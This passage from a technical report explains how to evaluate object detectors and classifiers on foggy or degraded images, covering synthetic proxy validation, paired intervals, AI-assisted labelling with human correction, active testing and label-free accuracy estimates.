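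The two sets also show different scenes. The detectors were trained on VisDrone, whereas the synthetic images show fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending. Faster R-CNN might have done just as badly on real photographs of those scenes. Testing the generator alone requires a natural sample that shows the same kinds of scene as the proxy.

The team compared the contents of the synthetic images with those of 194 real photographs of the same five scenes. Pedestrians appear in 81% of the real illegal-parking photographs and in none of the synthetic ones. Small objects are also scarce in the synthetic images. By definition, a quarter of the objects in each real group are smaller than that group's first quartile, but in three of the five synthetic groups, about 1% or less are that small. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that these differences caused the change in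 ranking. The comparison requires only labels, so an evaluator can do it before running any models. Testing the detectors on the same 194 photographs would have been a closer but smaller check than testing them on VisDrone.

### A worked example with 300 images

Suppose an evaluator wants to choose between models A and B for a camera often used in fog. On 2,000 synthetic images, A's accuracy is 5 points higher than B's, with an interval of 3 to 7. On 300 natural photographs, A gets 216 right (72%) and B gets 207 right (69%). Both are right on 189, only A is right on 27, only B is right on 18, and both are wrong on 66.

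A leads by 9 images, or 3 points. The models disagree on 45 images, or 15%, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.15 − 0.03²) / 300) = 0.022. The 95% interval is 3 ± 4.4 points, from −1.4 to +7.4, which includes zero, so the order of the two models is unresolved. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and combined the two separate standard errors, the margin would have been 7.3 points.

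How many more photographs would settle it depends on A's true lead, which the evaluator does not know. Using the paired sample-size formula from the cost estimates, with 15% disagreement and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| True lead of A | Total images needed | Beyond the first 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,750 | 11,450 |
| 2 points | 2,930 | 2,630 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 1,000 |
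| 5 points | 460 | 160 |

If the true difference is the observed 3 points, the evaluator needs about 1,000 more images. Blurred photographs would cost about $1,080 at GeoDE's price. Dense fog images would take roughly another 10,000 kilometres of driving at the rate Bijelic and colleagues managed. The evaluator should set the new total in advance, because adding small batches until the interval excludes zero would raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

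It may not be worth collecting them. The interval already makes it unlikely that A is more than about 1.4 points worse than B. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a loss of 2 points was acceptable, they could buy A now, though they still would not know whether the proxy was right about this pair.

### Score error and rank agreement

A proxy can rank models well and still give badly wrong scores, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues report both the mean absolute error of the scores and the rank correlation in their July 2026 study of face recognition. One of their measures is the share of genuine pairs a system rejects when its threshold is set so that it wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers. On this measure, the synthetic set MorphFace has an average rank correlation of about 0.9 with seven real sets, but its rejection rates are off by an average of 12 percentage points. Someone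 could use it to choose a system, but not to estimate how many travellers an airport's gates will turn away.

A single correction rarely fixes every model's score. In the road-debris case, the average drop in F1 was 0.126. Adding that to every synthetic score would overstate Gemini's F1 on real images by 0.05 and understate Rex-Omni's by 0.08.

A proxy's rank agreement with natural test sets should be judged against how well those sets agree with each other. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues set the thresholds so that no strangers matched, each real set had an average rank correlation of only 0.58 to 0.78 with the others. MorphFace's 0.79 is as high as could be expected on that measure, though it would be mediocre on one where real sets agree closely.

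Kang (2022), in *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?*, applied the same test to software that recognises a person across different cameras. Kang ran ten methods on three real datasets and one synthetic dataset, then measured how closely the datasets' rankings of the methods agreed. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that two datasets rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. Tau averaged 0.866 between the synthetic dataset and the real ones, and 0.870 between the real ones.

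Kang's conclusion that the synthetic set is statistically the same as a real one is too strong. The test compared only 12 values with 9, so it could have detected only a very large difference, and all the values came from the same ten methods. The two averages are close, which is better evidence.

Good methods also ranked differently across the real sets in that study. When the methods QAConv-GS and MGN were trained on the same dataset, QAConv-GS won by 15 points on one real set and lost by about 1 point on another. If a proxy had disagreed with either set, the cause might have been the choice of natural sample. With enough natural images, it helps to split them in half by place or day and count how many pairs of models change order between the halves.

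### Common mistakes

Many evaluators calculate a correlation from too few models. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluator* (2026), the standard error of a rank correlation across 15 models is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. With four models it would be 0.58, so a correlation of 0.8 would be very weak evidence of a true correlation. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation between two well-known language benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the set of models. They advise using at least ten. With fewer, listing the pairs and their intervals is better than calculating a correlation.

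Including very weak models makes agreement look better than it is. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks that agree well across a wide range of models often agree poorly on the top five. They recommend also reporting agreement within groups of closely ranked models. Kang's ten methods fall roughly into strong, middle and weak groups, so part of the agreement in that study comes from separating strong methods from weak ones. In the face study, 7 of the 24 models were trained only on synthetic faces, which may have widened the range of scores.

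Comparing many models creates false reversals by chance. If two models are equally good on natural images but clearly different on the proxy, there is a 2.5% chance that the pair will look reversed. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if every pair were like this, about five would look reversed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction, in which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/190, the next below 0.05/189, and so on. Correction matters less with the six pairs in the debris case, but the team's intervals don't include any.

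Tuning the proxy on the reference sample invalidates the check. Suppose someone tries 20 fog settings and keeps the one that ranks four models as the natural photographs do. If each setting ranked the models at random and independently, there would be a 57% chance that at least one matched perfectly. Settings of the same fog effect produce related rankings, so the true chance is lower, but the match is still weak evidence. The evaluator should tune on one part of the natural sample and check on another, taken on different days. The evaluator should also check whether any of the models were trained on the proxy data. Three of the synthetic face sets, including HyperFace, have the same names as the training data of some models in that study, and any overlap may have raised those models' scores.

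Checking a proxy for one condition does not validate a proxy for another. In the driving study by Agnihotri and colleagues, synthetic snow was a good proxy for real snow, but synthetic fog was a poor one for real fog, although both came from the same benchmark. A new camera or a new family of models can also change the result. Repeating the check takes less work than the first one if the evaluator has kept the natural images private, because new models only have to run on photographs that already have labels.

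## Measuring on natural images with fewer labels

An evaluator who already has thousands of unlabelled foggy photographs does not need a synthetic substitute. Labelling is the main remaining cost, and several methods reduce it. These methods suit deployed cameras, which routinely collect images in bad weather. They don't help an evaluator who has no foggy images yet, and they add little for commissioned photographs, whose labels are already known.

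### An AI grader corrected by people

In prediction-powered inference, an AI labels a large number of images, people label a few, and the few show how far off the AI is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general theory, but for a simple average the method is close to one that survey statisticians have long used. To measure a model's accuracy:

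1. Run the model on all the images and save its answers.
2. Have the AI label every image, and mark the model's answer right if it matches the AI's label.
3. Draw a random sample of the images and have people label those too.
4. On that sample, subtract the model's accuracy by human labels from its accuracy by AI labels. The difference is the AI's bias.
5. Subtract the bias from the model's accuracy, by AI labels, on the remaining images.

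As a formula,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y)

where f is 1 if the AI marks an answer right and 0 if not, and y is the same for the human label. The first sum covers the N images that only the AI labelled, and the second covers the n images that people labelled as well.

Suppose the AI marks a model 78% correct on 10,000 foggy photographs. On another 300, which people also labelled, the results are:

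| | Right by human label | Wrong by human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by AI label | 219 | 21 | 240 (80%) |
| Wrong by AI label | 3 | 57 | 60 (20%) |
| Total | 222 (74%) | 78 (26%) | 300 |

The AI's bias is 80 − 74 = 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 6 = 72%. This is lower than the 74% from the human labels because the AI passed a smaller share of answers in the large set than in the small one, which suggests that the 300 photographs were slightly easier than average.

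The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² stands for variance. The AI wrongly passes 7% of the answers and wrongly fails 1%, so the variance of f − y is 0.07 + 0.01 − 0.06² = 0.0764. The variance of f is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0764/300 + 0.1716/10,000), or 3.2 points. The 300 human labels alone give a margin of 5.0 points, and it would take about 700 of them to reach 3.2. More AI labels would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only bring the margin down to 3.1.

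The saving depends on how often the AI agrees with people. If it wrongly passed 15% of answers and wrongly failed 9%, its bias would still be 6 points, but the margin would be 5.6 points, wider than if the AI were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the AI's grades by a weight, λ, which is 1 in the plain method and 0 if the AI is ignored. With the best weight, about 0.35, the margin with this poorer grader would be 4.7 points. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.84, which barely changes the result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI is biased. However, the best weight has to be estimated, often from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns against assuming that adding very noisy AI labels can do no harm.

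The method makes no assumptions about how the AI works, only about the data. The images that people label must come from the same source as the rest, which in practice means a random sample. If annotators drop the photographs they can't read, the sample is no longer random, and the correction will be too small if the AI mislabels those photographs. The AI's labels must also be independent of the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that using the same data to build the predictor and to correct it makes the interval too narrow, so an evaluator should not use the 300 images to tune the AI's instructions. Annotators should not see the AI's labels either, since they might copy its mistakes and hide part of the bias.

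### When the AI fails on the same images

The main danger is that the AI labeller and the model under test make the same mistake. If thick fog causes both to classify a distant van as a car, the evaluation counts the model's wrong answer as correct.

There are good reasons to expect vision models to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both papers studied language models, so they are only indirect evidence about vision models. Fog is a further reason to expect shared errors, because the detail it keeps from reaching the camera is missing for every model.

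AI labels are good on ordinary pictures. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) trained image taggers on AI labels for the photo collections COCO and Objects365. These taggers scored about 0.5 and 1.4 points lower in mean average precision than taggers trained on human labels. AI can also catch human errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked difficult ImageNet pictures and, for about half of them, accepted the AI's answer or added it to their own.

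*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested four vision-language models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, of which 1,130 were blurred, badly framed or rotated. All four models identified products less accurately in the poor photographs, and did worse still when a photograph had several faults. The models were not all sensitive to the same faults, so several are worth trying as the labeller. Gohari and colleagues got poor labels from SAM3 on unlit highways, which also suggests that degraded images are harder to label.

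Some labelling systems let the AI label the images it is sure of and send the rest to people. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports that having people review only the most suspicious labels saves up to 90% of the human cost, and that for most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels come within 2% of models trained on human labels. This is a reasonable way to make training data, but it is riskier for a test set because people never review the errors the AI makes confidently. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) tried automatic labelling on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption. As severity rose, the system's share of false labels changed little, but it could label fewer images, so a test set limited to those images would leave out many of the hard ones.

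A random human-labelled sample corrects the average even if the model shares every one of the AI's errors. Each shared error marks a wrong prediction as correct, and a random sample contains these errors in the same proportion as the full set, apart from chance. The estimate is therefore unbiased, because on average it equals mean(f) − [mean(f) − mean(y)] = mean(y), the accuracy by human labels. Shared errors do widen the margin of error.

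The correction is only right for the average, though. Suppose 5% of the photographs show dense fog, and the AI marks 80% of the model's answers on them as right when only 40% are. Subtracting the overall bias of 6 points gives 74%, which is 34 points too high. A separate correction for dense fog would avoid this error, but only about 15 of the 300 human-labelled photographs would show dense fog, so its margin of error would be about 25 points. Labelling 200 dense-fog photographs would reduce the margin to about 8 points. The evaluator would then have to weight each group by its true share of the images when calculating overall accuracy, because dense fog would be over-represented among the human labels.

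The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not fit both equally well. If the AI overstates model A's score by 6 points but model B's by only 2, perhaps because A and the AI come from the same developer, applying A's correction to both makes B look 4 points worse than it is, which could easily reverse the ranking. Calculating the bias separately for each model avoids this error and needs no extra labels, because a person's label for an image can be compared with any model's answer.

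*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the human labels to estimate how often the AI passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. In the example, it passes 219 of 222 right answers (98.6%) and 21 of 78 wrong ones (26.9%). Since it passes 78% of answers overall, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.78 − 0.269)/(0.986 − 0.269), or 71%. The paper builds these rates into a statistical test with a controlled false-positive rate, which suits deciding whether a model meets a required standard.

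### Choosing the images to label

Active testing saves labels by choosing the images that are likely to be most informative. If a model is almost certainly right about 9,000 photographs in a set of 10,000, most of a random sample goes on confirming that. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct labels.
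2. For each unlabelled image, use the surrogate to estimate the chance that the model under test is wrong.
3. Draw an image at random, with a probability q proportional to that chance, and have a person label it.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the new label if this is affordable, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.
5. Average the model's errors, giving less weight to images that were more likely to be drawn.

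Without the weights in step 5, the model would look worse than it is, because the labelled images are harder than average. If there are N images and M will be labelled, the weight of the m-th image drawn is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

With 10,000 images and a budget of 300 labels, the first image drawn has a weight of 0.27 if its probability of being drawn was four times the average. If every image has the same probability, all the weights are 1 and the method becomes ordinary random sampling.

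The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, but its precision depends on the surrogate. Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image sets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At those rates, a test that needs 2,017 randomly sampled labels would need roughly 500 to 1,000. None of these sets was corrupted, so the same saving may not hold for images taken in fog.

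The surrogate has to make different mistakes from the model under test. When Kossen and colleagues used a small network as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, because the network was confident about many of its errors. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was a better surrogate than any of the neural networks in that experiment. This advice is harder to follow in fog, where different models can make the same errors.

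An image can also distort the result if the surrogate underestimates the model's chance of getting it wrong. If that image has a tenth of the average probability of being drawn and happens to be drawn first, its weight is 9.7, so a single error counts almost ten times. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability to limit this. They report median errors for their image experiments, which can hide a few very bad runs.

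By 2025 the method needed less computation. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that the surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need retraining as labels arrive. They also introduced a way to estimate the error from a single run, so evaluators can check whether the method is working. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines active testing with AI labels.

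Someone who tests a new model every month may still prefer a random sample. Images chosen to expose one model's errors give a valid estimate for another model if the sampling weights are kept, but the estimate may be imprecise.

### Estimates without any labels

Other methods estimate accuracy on corrupted images with no new labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method can work for every distribution shift. For example, two sets of foggy photographs could be identical even though a grey shape is a van in one set and a bus in the other. The model would give the same answers with the same confidence on both sets, but its accuracy would differ. Every label-free method therefore has to assume something about the shift.

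According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a common assumption is that the mix of images has changed but the relation between images and labels has not. Under this assumption, an evaluator can reweight labelled images to match the new mix. This fails for fog if the labelled set contains no foggy images.

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, uses the model's confidence in its own answers:

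1. On labelled ordinary images, measure the model's error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of ordinary images below t equals that error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate on corrupted images as the share of them that fall below t.

If a model gets 10% of clear photographs wrong, and its confidence is below 0.62 on 10% of clear photographs, then the threshold t is 0.62. If 34% of the foggy photographs fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy in fog is 66%. The method assumes that the share of photographs below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. If the model is confidently wrong in fog, the estimate will be too high. The method also needs the model's confidence scores, which some commercial models do not provide.

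Its reported errors vary enormously between studies. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| Study | CIFAR-10, synthetic corruptions | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | ImageNet, natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2022) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| *ALSA* (2025) | 2.3 | 1.3 and 4.6 | – | – |
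| Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) | 14.2 | 12.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

*ALSA* (2025) reports two natural CIFAR-10 sets separately. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included networks saved at different points in training, which may explain the large errors on CIFAR-10. Most of the natural shifts here are new test sets collected in the same way as the originals, such as ImageNet-V2, so a small error on them is weak evidence that the error would be small on images of real fog.

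In the 2026 study, thresholded confidence had an average error of about 8.5 points across 18 groups of test sets. The error was higher, at 10.3 points, when labels from CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, were treated as the truth. Li, Zhao and colleagues reduced the error to 6.5 points by combining CLIP's predictions with those of the model under test and then applying a threshold. When they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1 points, so CLIP contributed less than one might expect.

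For a model with a true accuracy of 72%, an average error of 6.5 points matches that of an estimate from about 30 randomly sampled labelled images. Someone who can spend an hour labelling simple object classes will usually get a more accurate estimate from the labels.

Errors can be far larger if the mix of classes changes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusted the confidence scores separately for each class. They tested this on synthetic corruptions and on skin photographs from seven other collections. Across three classification tasks, their combined method had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. But when a CIFAR-10 test contained only the two classes that were rarest in training, the average error was 27.0 points for existing methods and 21.7 with the adjustment.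 A foggy road may well have a different mix of cars, cyclists and pedestrians from a sunny one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend checking the estimate on a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

Agreement between models offers another estimate, and it comes with a partial check. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, noticed that when models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted images fall on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels. The simplest version has four steps:

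1. Run several models on labelled ordinary images and unlabelled corrupted ones.
2. For each pair of models, calculate the share of images on which they give the same answer, separately for each set.
3. Transform these shares with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Estimate each model's accuracy on corrupted images from Φ⁻¹(corrupted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

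On CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary images has a probit value of 1.645, so its estimated probit value in fog is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.5 points on synthetic fog, 1.3 on synthetic snow and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2. The error rose to 5.0 points on photographs from wildlife camera traps, which of these sets are the closest to images from a deployed outdoor camera. An evaluator can look for signs of such errors without labels by checking how well a straight line fits the agreement rates. The line explained only 42% of their variation for the camera-trap photographs, compared with more than 99%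 for fog.

The check can fail if the models share errors. If every model calls a distant van a car, they agree perfectly and the estimate is too high. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) argues more generally that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect, which makes error estimates based on agreement unreliable. Using models from different developers reduces the risk, but may not reduce it much as models become more alike.

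Label-free estimates are most useful for monitoring a deployed camera. They take very little computation, so the operator can calculate them every day and use a sudden fall in confidence or agreement to choose which images to have labelled. These estimates can miss errors when the models confidently make the same mistake, so the operator should also have people label a small random sample at regular intervals.
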